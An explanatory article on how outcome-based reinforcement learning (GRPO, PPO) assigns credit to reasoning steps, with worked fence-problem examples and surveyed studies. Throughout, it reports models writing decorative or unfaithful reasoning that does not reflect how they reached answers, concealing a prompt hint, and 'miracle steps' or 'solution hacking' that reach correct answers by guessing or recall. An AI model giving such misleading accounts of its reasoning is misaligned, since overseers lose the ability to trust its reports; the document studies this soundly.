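# Credit assignment across reasoning steps: how reinforcement learning rewards the wrong steps, and what can be done about it

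## What is credit assignment, and what can be wrong with a reasoning step?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions contributed to a result, when the learner sees only the result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what came before a high reward. In the past few years it has become a practical problem for language models. Developers train many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, but reward them only for a correct answer. The same reward then applies to thousands of words of reasoning, including any that are wrong or had nothing to do with the answer.

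### From board games to written reasoning

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described the credit assignment problem for machines that learn chess or checkers. A win or loss results from a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Suppose a chess player wins in forty moves. On move 12 she leaves a bishop undefended, but her opponent doesn't notice, and on move 30 she finds the attack that wins the game. A learner that strengthens all forty moves because the game was a win also strengthens the blunder.

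The simplest answer is to give every decision an equal share of the credit. Minsky thought this could work where the decisions are nearly independent, but that machines whose decisions are that independent would be correspondingly weak problem-solvers. As a warning, he described a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It produced 64 instructions at random, ran them, and used each success to strengthen individual instructions in their fixed places. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction does little alone, so Minsky held that credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together. He had more praise for Samuel's checkers program, which learned without waiting for the end of the game. At each move it compared its direct estimate of a position with the estimate it got by looking several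 moves ahead, and learned from the difference.

The same framework applies to a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to pick its next action based on its current state. For a language model, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability.

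A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts traces at around 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. A step is a unit of the trace that can be given credit, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Steps have no natural boundaries. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) finds that researchers mostly split traces at sentences or blank lines, and warns that the size of a step then depends on the formatting habits a model picked up in training.

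An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. When a program checks the answer, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is attractive because nobody has to read the reasoning trace. But every point in the trace except the last carries a reward of zero, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) identifies this sparsity as the root of the credit problem.

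The value of a point in a trace is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer from there. (Textbooks define value as the expected sum of future rewards, which equals this probability when the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end.) The advantage of a trace or a step is how much better it did than expected. Training makes the text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO, a widely used training method, gives every token of a trace the same advantage, which is Minsky's equal share again. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter traces. That is surprising, because a trace in which each line builds on the last is more like Friedberg's programs than like a set of independent decisions.

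### Four traces for one fence

To illustrate the difficulties, suppose a model is given a standard school problem: find the largest rectangle, by area, that 100 feet of fence can enclose. The answer is a square with 25-foot sides, which encloses 625 square feet. Here are four traces the model might write.

- The sound trace: "Call the sides x and y. The fence gives 2x + 2y = 100, so y = 50 − x. The area is x(50 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and at x = 50 and peaks halfway between, at x = 25. Then y is 25 as well, and 25 × 25 = 625." Answer: 625.
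- The lucky trace: "Of all shapes with a given perimeter, the square encloses the most area. So the rectangle is a square with sides of 100 ÷ 4 = 25, and 25 × 25 = 625." Answer: 625. The opening claim is false. A circle of fence 100 feet around encloses about 796 square feet.
- The slipped trace matches the sound trace word for word until the multiplication, which comes out as "25 × 25 = 600". Answer: 600.
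- The decorative trace matches the sound trace in every word, answer included. But it comes from a different model, one that has met this textbook problem so often that it would answer 625 before writing anything. Change any 25 in its working to a 30 and it still answers 625.

Suppose that in the first three cases the model's written steps match how it actually worked. An outcome reward then gives full credit to the sound, lucky and decorative traces and none to the slipped trace, even though three quarters of the slipped trace is correct.

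### Valid, useful, used, faithful

A step in these traces can be "good" in at least four senses, and a step that is good in one sense may not be good in another.

A step is valid if it follows logically from the question and the steps before it. Lee and Hockenmaier find two common tests for this: whether the earlier steps entail the new one, and, in mathematics, whether the step is correct. They treat agreement with the question as a separate criterion, groundedness, so a line that misreads 100 feet as 120 would be ungrounded. The broader definition above also counts that misreading as invalid. The lucky trace has an invalid first line but a correct final answer. This makes it a flawed positive, which is a trace with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step. A step can also be valid without helping to solve the problem. For example, "A rectangle has four right angles" is valid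 but doesn't help reach the answer, 625.

A step is useful if it raises the value, which is the probability of a correct final answer, whether or not the step is valid. For example, the false line about squares is invalid but can be useful because it points to the right rectangle. A model might reach 625 in six attempts out of ten from the bare question, and in nine out of ten if it first writes that line. Lee and Hockenmaier call this property utility and stress that neither it nor validity implies the other. They also describe long traces in which a model makes a mistake, writes that the reasoning so far is not correct, and recovers. Existing measures tend to give such passages lower scores, although the recovery may be why the model reached the correct answer.

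A reasoning step is used if its text affects the final answer and unused if it does not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test for this by slightly altering the numbers in a step, prompting the model to answer at once, and measuring how much its confidence in the original answer changes. They call steps that matter "true-thinking" steps and steps with minimal effect "decorative-thinking" steps. They also tested self-checks, the passages where a model appears to verify its own work, by corrupting the numbers earlier in a trace but leaving a correct self-check in place. In one case the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it gave the wrong answer, as if the check were not there. On a standard set of mathematics problems, over 30 percent of steps in Kimi-K2.6, a large recent open model, had almost no measured effect on the answer.

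Their score deliberately ignores direction, so it counts a mistake that ruins the answer as much as a step that rescues it. Such a mistake is used, but it isn't useful. A step is useful if it raises the chance of success across all the ways the model might continue from it, even if it doesn't affect the answer in this one trace. For example, a model can write a helpful equation, drop it two lines later, and reach the answer by another route.

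Faithfulness is a property of the whole trace. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation by which the model reached its answer. Some of the literature instead uses the word to mean agreement with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity because a trace can show exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. The slipped trace is an example. The paper proposes testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

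Strictly, that test detects only whether the model uses the trace to reach its answer. If editing the trace doesn't change the answer, the trace is weak evidence about the computation, as Nwadike and colleagues point out. If the answer does change, the trace affected it but may still leave out a cause. They cite work arguing that a hint in the prompt can influence an answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions the hint. A model could also settle on an answer internally and then write an accurate report of how it got there, in which case editing the report wouldn't change the answer.

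| Trace | Valid? | Useful? | Used? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky | No, the first claim is false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slipped | Yes, up to the multiplication | Yes, up to the multiplication | Yes | Yes |
| Decorative | Yes | No, the model would answer 625 anyway | No | No |

The table makes usefulness, use and faithfulness look as if they travel together. They need not. With a little contrivance, each of the four properties can appear without the other three:

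- Valid only: any line of the decorative trace.
- Useful only: a model writes the false claim about squares, which would improve its chances over many continuations. This time it drops the thought, recalls 625 from a textbook, and never mentions the recall.
- Used only: a note in the prompt wrongly gives the answer as 600. The model writes "25 × 25 = 600" to match, keeps quiet about the note, and copies its answer from that line.
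- Faithful only: a model has already multiplied wrongly and settled on 600. It then writes "25 × 25 is 600", which is an accurate report of a mistake and changes nothing.

Zhang makes the related point that predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution are different quantities, and that researchers should not combine them into one unspecified number called credit. He also proves that a written record is sometimes not enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. For example, a system might take a certain step when a hidden coin lands heads, skip it on tails, and succeed every time. If the step was essential on heads and would have been harmless on tails, it helps on average. If it was unnecessary on heads and would have caused failure on tails, it hurts on average. The record is the same in both cases. The proof concerns systems with hidden states, and a language model is an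 easier case, because an experimenter who has the model can rerun it from any point in its text. Still, the sound and decorative traces contain the same words, so reading them more carefully will not distinguish them.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Noise is credit that a step receives because of what happened elsewhere in the trace. The early lines of the slipped trace lose credit for a multiplication error they didn't cause, and an idle remark in a successful trace gains some. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, found that more than 60 percent of first errors in failed traces came after the fiftieth step, so a failed trace can contain a good deal of sound work. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to locate the errors, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy. Given enough traces, noise should mostly cancel, because the equation y = 50 − x will appear in more successes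 than failures. But this may take a lot of traces, and Yang and colleagues warn that with hundreds of steps per trace, the noise can overwhelm the learning signal.

Reward for invalid steps that lead to right answers does not cancel in this way. The false claim about squares earns credit because it raises the success rate on questions about rectangular fences, so training on more of these questions will only reinforce it. An outcome reward favors steps that help reach the right answer, and it will not penalize the claim until the claim leads to a wrong one. For example, if the same model is asked for the largest area of any shape that 100 feet of fence can enclose, the claim gives 625 square feet, while the right answer is about 796.

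Credit can also go to text that did not produce the answer. In the decorative trace, the model got the answer by recalling a familiar problem, but training also makes the algebra more likely. Collecting more traces from this model will not expose the mistake, since the answer is right every time. Checking the algebra line by line will not expose it either, since every line is correct.

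## How does a reward for the final answer reach each step?

A language model learns through changes to its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token is. Trainers turn an outcome reward into these changes with the policy gradient, a method that is much older than reasoning models and works the same way regardless of a step's content.

### From one reward to thousands of tokens

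Training aims for a high average reward. For one question, the average is a sum over every trace the model could write:

average reward = Σ P(trace) × R(trace)

Here P is the trace's probability and R is its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sum is the chance of a right answer. Its gradient, written ∇, is the direction in parameter space along which the sum rises fastest. The parameters affect only the probabilities, so the gradient is Σ ∇P(trace) × R(trace).

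Nobody can add that up over all possible traces. Murphy sets out the standard way around the problem, which uses the identity ∇P = P × ∇log P. Substituting it gives a sum weighted by probability, which is an average, and a trainer can estimate an average by letting the model write some traces:

∇(average reward) = average over sampled traces of R(trace) × ∇log P(trace)

A trace's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ∇log P(trace) splits into one term per token, and R(trace) multiplies every term. Each term is the direction that makes one token more likely in its context. We call the number multiplying it the push on that token. In this simplest version, the push on every token is the whole trace's reward. This equal credit follows from the algebra and doesn't require assuming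 that the tokens contributed equally.

Murphy notes that a token can't affect rewards that arrived before it, so the token's update can ignore them. This removes a lot of noise in a game that awards points along the way. It doesn't help with an outcome reward, which arrives after the last token, because no token has earlier rewards to ignore.

The plain update also has an odd feature. A failed trace has a reward of 0 and produces no push at all, while a success pushes up all its tokens even on a question the model nearly always solves. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward to expect. This doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so an extra push that every candidate shares has no effect on average:

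Σ π(token) × ∇log π(token) = Σ ∇π(token) = ∇1 = 0

The baseline changes the amount of noise. If the baseline equals the value at that point in the trace, subtracting it from the reward gives a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

### Eight attempts at the fence problem

GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced and later used to train its R1 model, takes the baseline from other attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of traces, a program marks each one, and trace i gets the advantage

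A = (reward of trace i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

GRPO then copies this number to every token of the trace.

Suppose an early version of the model tries the fence problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 625, twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Every token of a correct trace therefore gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

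The scale of the rewards doesn't change these figures. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation still gives +1.73 and −0.58. The definition of the standard deviation makes a small difference, as noted in *OR Else* (2026). Dividing the sum of squared distances by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

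Now suppose the two correct traces are the sound one and the lucky one, and the slipped trace is among the six failures. The slipped trace and two other failures open with the same equation as the sound trace, y = 50 − x, before going wrong. The equation therefore gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero. The false claim that a square encloses the most area appears only in the lucky trace and gets +1.73. So this group makes the model more likely to write the false claim but doesn't change how likely it is to write the equation. Within the slipped trace, "25 × 25 = 600" gets −0.58, and so does each of the correct lines before it.

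The result is zero because traces with the equation succeeded one time in four, the same rate as the whole group. A sentence gains credit when traces containing it succeed more often than the group, and loses credit when they succeed less often.

The model behind the decorative trace recalls 625 every time, so all eight answers in its group would be right. Every reward would equal the mean, so training would neither reinforce nor discourage the algebra. The algebra gets credit only if the recall sometimes fails. With seven successes and one failure, each successful trace gets +0.38 and the failed one gets −2.65, regardless of the algebra they contain.

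### When every attempt fails

A group of eight failures also produces no training signal, because each reward equals the mean. Training therefore neither reinforces the correct steps in those traces nor discourages the mistakes. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing zero by zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how much a group teaches in general. If k of G traces are correct, the group's update is exactly

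√(k(G − k)) ÷ G × (average direction of the correct traces − average direction of the wrong ones)

The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight traces succeed, 0.43 when two do, 0.33 when one does, and 0 when all eight succeed or all eight fail. The formula covers the first update on newly generated traces and leaves out some of the safeguards that trainers add.

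Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G traces is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5 percent success rate, that is about 66 percent of groups of eight and 4 percent of groups of 64. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B had solved each problem in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44 percent of the problems would produce a unanimous group on a given try, from which the model would learn nothing. About 11 percent were solved either every time or never, so on those figures no group size would help. Yang and colleagues found that, on a set of Olympiad-level problems, over 80 percent of groups had no correct trace at the start of training.

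DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every trace gets the same reward and samples replacements. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Penalizing every failed trace by a fixed amount would produce an update but little guidance, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a negative advantage marks a trace as bad without indicating what to write instead.

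### Two ways to divide the credit differently

PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, gives different tokens in the same trace different credit. It trains a second network alongside the model to estimate the value at each point in the text. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, a step's credit is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the estimated value after it.

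Here is the trace with the multiplication error, which the model never catches, using a perfect value network. The success rates are invented. GRPO's figures omit the division by the standard deviation so that the two methods are comparable.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Push from PPO | Push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2x + 2y = 100, so y = 50 − x" | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
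| "The area peaks at x = 25" | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| "25 × 25 = 600" | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.25 |

PPO's three pushes add up to −0.25, the final reward minus the starting value, and would do so for any estimates in the middle rows, because each estimate is added once and subtracted once. The value network therefore affects how credit is divided among the steps but not the total for the trace, and the division is right only if the estimates are good. Murphy describes the choice as one between noise and bias, because the actual reward is a noisy guide to a step's worth but correct on average, while the network's estimate is steadier but can be consistently wrong. PPO usually blends the two. The VinePPO paper, which replaces the network with fresh samples, reports that the network's estimates were poor on reasoning traces.

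The network also takes a lot of compute to train and memory to store, which is why GRPO does without it. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that with enough samples GRPO performs as well as an ideal algorithm that has access to the true value function. This result strongly supports using the group mean as a baseline. But a group mean can estimate only the value at the question, before the model has written anything, so every step in a trace still gets the same credit.

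Length normalization also changes how much credit or blame each token gets. The original GRPO formula divides each trace's push by its number of tokens, so a longer wrong trace is penalized less per token. With the −0.58 from the fence example, each token gets −0.00058 in a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that in one of 10,000. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that failed attempts run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones on average, so the reduction could be large. Dr. GRPO, a revision of the method, was designed partly to remove a bias of this kind, which according to *OR Else* can favor longer responses.

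Ding and colleagues train with another version that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token counts the same in a short trace as in a long one. The four pushes on y = 50 − x then cancel as described above. With the original formula, they would cancel only if the four traces were equally long.

PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which limits how far one batch of traces can change the model. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction training pushes it, that token stops contributing to the update.

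### What the push on a step averages to

One group of eight is a small sample, so much of its effect on the fence traces was luck. The reward's effect is clearer over many samples. Ignoring length normalization and clipping, we can consider one step that the model might write at a given point in a trace.

The average reward of the traces that pass through the step is, by definition, the value after it. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which tends toward the value at the bare question. So the step's average push reflects how much better the model's chances are after it than they were at the start. Some of that improvement may belong to earlier steps. But anything the model could have written at this point would have shared in the earlier improvement, and a push that all candidates share cancels, for the same reason that a baseline does no harm. What remains is the value after the step minus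 the value before it, which is the step's true advantage. If each candidate step had its own adjustable score, the average change in that score would be proportional to

probability of the step × (value after − value before)

The constant of proportionality comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It varies between questions but is the same for every step on a given question, so it can't turn a gain into a loss. Bay and Yearick calculate that in large groups it approaches 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the question. That is 2 for a question the model solves half the time, and about 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. Dr. GRPO drops the division, so a given improvement in the success rate counts equally on every question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this puts less weight on questions with only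 a few correct attempts, where a success may be especially informative. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 artificial questions, the success rate on the hardest quarter rose to 99 percent with GRPO and 88 percent with Dr. GRPO. The simulation represented each question by a single adjustable number, so a real language model may behave differently.

These weights matter when a step helps on one question and hurts on another. Suppose the model solves the rectangle problem 95 percent of the time and the version with any shape allowed 50 percent of the time. The false claim about squares raises the success rate on the rectangle problem and lowers it on the other. Under GRPO, each percentage point gained on the rectangle problem counts more than twice as much as each point lost on the other.

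### Noise that shrinks and error that stays

In the earlier rectangle problem, the model's success rate rises from six in ten to nine in ten once it has written the false claim. An idle opening remark, such as "This is a nice problem", leaves the rate at six in ten, so its true advantage is zero. But in any single trace the remark gets a push of +0.4 or −0.6 (before GRPO's division), depending on whether the later steps lead to a correct answer. Over 100 traces the average push is zero, give or take 0.05, and over 10,000 traces it is zero, give or take 0.005.

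The false claim raises the value from 0.6 to 0.9, so its true advantage is +0.3. Its average estimated advantage is 0.3 ± 0.03 over 100 traces and 0.3 ± 0.003 over 10,000, so more samples only make training reward the false claim more consistently. A perfect value network would assign the same +0.3 immediately. Better value estimates reduce noise, but they don't fix this error, which comes from using value to measure whether a step is good.

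If a piece of text doesn't affect the model's chance of answering correctly, the reward doesn't make that text more or less likely on average. Algebra that the model ignores, for example, can become more likely after one batch and less likely after the next. The reward therefore doesn't consistently push the model to remove the algebra or to make it describe how the model actually got the answer.

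The noise takes longer to average out in a longer trace. The true advantages of all the steps add up to the reward minus the starting value, as the table for the slipped trace shows. Each advantage averages zero given the text before it, so the variances also add up, and their total is the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. A longer trace divides the same total among more steps. For a question with a 50 percent success rate, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage of a step is about 0.16 in a trace of 10 steps and 0.05 in a trace of 100. But the push on each step includes the luck of the whole trace, about 0.5 in either direction. Reducing the noise to the size of a typical step's effect therefore takes roughly 10 samples of that step in the short trace and 100 in the long one.

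Even this estimate is optimistic, because in a trace of several hundred steps the model will almost never write the same step in the same context twice. The averaging must therefore happen across similar steps in different traces, and it works only as far as the network treats them as similar. But the credit may be concentrated in a few decisive steps, such as the multiplication error, and those will stand out much sooner than the typical figure suggests.

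How long a false but helpful claim persists depends on the mix of training questions, so no comparable calculation predicts it. A theorem that GRPO favors correct reasoning assumes that valid reasoning reaches right answers more often than invalid reasoning does. The claim about squares would violate that assumption on a training set full of questions about rectangular fences.

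## How often are wrong steps rewarded?

Under GRPO, a trace that reaches the right answer through an invalid step gets the same advantage as a sound trace for the same question. To estimate how common such traces are, researchers have people or a strong model check traces with correct answers for mistakes. In October 2025, Ding and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B on problems from DAPO-Math, a collection used for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B marked 20 to 40 percent of the traces with correct answers as flawed. Ding and colleagues had not yet done any training of their own, so the figure describes traces at the start of training with an outcome reward.

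Some of these flaws are much worse than slips. In one problem from the AIME, an American high-school competition, Alice picks a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists all 2,024 finite sets of positive integers whose largest member is in A. The task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers. A number a is the largest member of 2^(a−1) sets, so writing 2,024 as a sum of different powers of two gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which adds up to 55. Qwen2.5-Math-7B miscounted the sets, assumed that A was {1, 2, ..., n}, found that no n worked, and settled on n = 10 anyway. The numbers from 1 to 10 also add up to 55, so the trace earns full reward.

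### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on outcome rewards, then collected four traces for each of 170 mathematics problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of the ways flawed reasoning had reached correct answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the traces and sorted the flaws into six types.

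| Type of flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4 |
| Overgeneralization from a few cases | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it |
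| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case with the largest area |
| Errors irrelevant to the outcome | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |

These errors differ a lot in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for the missing check on x, but crossing out the sixes is nonsense and fails on almost any other fraction. The lucky fence trace would probably count as an unverified assumption, since its false claim about all shapes happens to give the right rectangle.

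### Does the model already have the answer?

Miracle steps are the most puzzling type. Mang and colleagues describe a case in which the model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and on the next line wrote the correct value, x = 73. In an example from Ding and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B made an algebra mistake, tried k = 5 in the wrong equation, and got 60 where it needed 0. It repeated the check, got 60 again, and then gave 5 as its answer, which was correct.

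Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could reach such answers without its written reasoning. To test this, they made the 4B model answer without any working and collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps many of the most probable outputs instead of just one. The correct answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only about 6 percent of the time. The competition problems were also difficult for this model, which solved fewer than 20 percent of them on a single attempt even with full working.

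They think the most likely explanation is that many of these questions and answers were in the model's pretraining data, the huge body of text it was first trained on. The model would then reproduce the answer without being able to reconstruct the derivation. If so, the rewarded text didn't produce the answer, as with the decorative trace, but here it is also wrong.

This evidence is only correlational, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge. An answer can be among the 64 candidates because the model remembers it, because it can solve the problem without writing anything down, or because the numbers in the question narrow the options. For an AIME problem about a game with up to 2,024 tokens, the candidates included 1012, 675, 506 and 404, which are close to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. The correct answer, 809, is close to two fifths. That looks more like educated guessing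 than memory. Mang and colleagues respond that guessing should work much less well on OlympiadBench, whose competition problems have more varied answers, including formulas and functions, yet the success rate there was comparable.

Even if the model remembers an answer, that memory may not cause the miracle step. The 63 percent figure means the model often had the answer available but made some other kind of mistake. The labelled sample also contains only 21 miracle steps, so if the comparison rests on that sample, chance could account for part of the 20-point gap. A more direct test would be to change the numbers in each problem, so that the remembered answer is wrong, and see whether miracle steps become rarer.

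### Stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. They chose questions that their 4B model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Human annotators graded one response from each model to each question. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 (14 percent), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30 percent), 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet (42 percent) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48 percent). On a geometry question about four points on a line, all four models overlooked that the points could come in a different order.

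These numbers show that stronger models make the same kinds of mistakes, but not how often, because the questions were chosen to provoke such mistakes. The samples are also small. o4-mini's explanations were so brief that the annotators sometimes struggled to judge them, which may have raised its rate.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (16 percent) came with at least one false step. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author resolved disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. He settled 16 of the 24 cases this way. The models wrote these solutions as numbered steps for a reader,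 so the rate may differ in the longer private reasoning that companies train and usually don't publish.

The answer key also gave a wrong or physically impossible answer for 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely. Training against such a key would reward traces with wrong final answers too.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the correct answer by guessing, searching or trial and error instead of using the skill the problem is meant to test. Across recent frontier models, their detector flagged between 8 and 44 percent of correct answers, including 21 percent for GPT-5.5 and 11 percent for Kimi K3. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2 percent on common mathematics problems to 28 percent on Olympiad-level ones and 37 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

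This rise with difficulty matters because GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes. When only one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets seven times the weight that each correct answer gets when seven are correct. So a correct answer gets the most weight on the questions where it is most likely to be a fluke.

### Other subjects

Flawed positives seem to be more common on multiple-choice questions. Ding and colleagues trained a 32B model on mathematics with outcome rewards and had Qwen3-32B judge the traces that reached correct answers. It found flaws in 16 percent of them on the 2024 AIME, 11 percent on the 2025 AIME, and 46 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When people checked 20 such traces from each benchmark, they found flaws in 4, 1 and 10, respectively. A model that has made a mistake can still pick the closest of four options,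 whereas an AIME answer has to match exactly.

Ren and colleagues found that in chemistry, a model often recalls a plausible compound and checks that it fits the data, without ruling out alternatives. Their detector flagged 31 percent of GPT-5.5's solutions in chemistry, 26 percent in mathematics and 11 percent in physics. These figures include solutions with wrong answers as well as right ones.

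In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted flawed positives during the training of a model that answers questions about images. In one example, the model correctly counts four horses in a picture, but only because it misses one horse and invents another. Over one pass through the training data, the model produced about 230,000 responses, and 8.9 percent had a correct answer but reasoning that two judge models both rejected. Among correct answers alone, the share was roughly 15 percent, calculated from the paper's totals. People checked 1,000 of the rejected responses and confirmed a flaw in 96 percent of them, so the count probably contains few false alarms.

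The highest figures come from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which reports that 50 to 69 percent of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning. Even on grade-school mathematics, the average was 55 percent. The study counts a trace as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on a reasoning scale, so these figures depend on that cutoff.

### How reliable are the judges?

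Most of these counts depend on a language model as judge, and judges make mistakes in both directions. Mang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a precision of 98 percent when it labels a trace sound, but it is less reliable when it labels one flawed. Annotators rejected 93 of the 388 traces it flagged as flawed, or 24 percent, although it missed only 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. For the model trained on outcomes, Gemini's labels would put the share of flawed traces among those with correct answers at 46 percent, compared with 38 percent according to the annotators.

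The errors are unevenly spread across the four sets of problems. These figures combine the outcome-trained model with a second version that had a different reward:

| Problem set | Correct traces | Flawed according to annotators | Flagged by Gemini | Flags that annotators rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 | 50 (53%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 | 8 (22%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 | 17 (14%) |
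| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 | 18 (13%) |

On MATH500, the set with the fewest flaws, more than half of the flaws Gemini reported were false alarms. This problem is common when counting rare faults, because a judge has more chances to raise a false alarm when more of the traces are sound.

Ding and colleagues tested their judge, Qwen3-32B, on traces with known labels. It found 91 percent of the flawed traces, and 85 percent of its flags were right. If those rates carried over to DAPO-Math, the true range would be about 19 to 37 percent instead of 20 to 40, but the Gemini results suggest that they may not. A smaller judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, found 98 percent of the flawed traces, but nearly a third of its flags were wrong. Ding and colleagues saw that such over-critical judges often flag trivial things, such as an unsimplified fraction. *LSR-Ben* (2026) finds that general-purpose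 language models also tend to be over-critical, while process reward models, which are trained to score single steps, more often overlook errors.

The rates reported by Ren and colleagues could be too high or too low, because their detector both raises false alarms and misses hacked solutions. They call the rates lower bounds because the detector found only 61 percent of the hacked solutions that human experts had identified, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 17 percent of the solutions the experts considered clean. In the expert-labelled sample, these errors almost cancelled out, with the detector flagging 32 percent of solutions and the experts 35 percent. With the same error rates, the detector would overcount whenever the true share was below about 30 percent. The error rates must vary, though, because several of the reported figures are below 17 percent.

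Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight models judged reasoning traces better when they knew the correct answer. Knowing it helped them catch 30 percentage points more of the flawed traces that ended in a wrong answer. For flawed traces that ended in the right answer, they found no evidence of improvement (the estimate was 8 points worse, within the margin of error). A full worked solution may help more. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a 32B judge caught 50 percent of flawed positives when it had only the final answer and 82 percent when it had a solution to compare against. However, the same model had already rejected every test trace when given the solution, which favors that condition. The 82 percent score therefore also means that the judge reversed its own verdict on almost one trace in five.

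### What counts as a flaw?

These studies count different things, so better judges wouldn't make them agree. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a certain 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, found that the primes must be near 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is right. Every step is valid, so the trace isn't a flawed positive in the sense used here.

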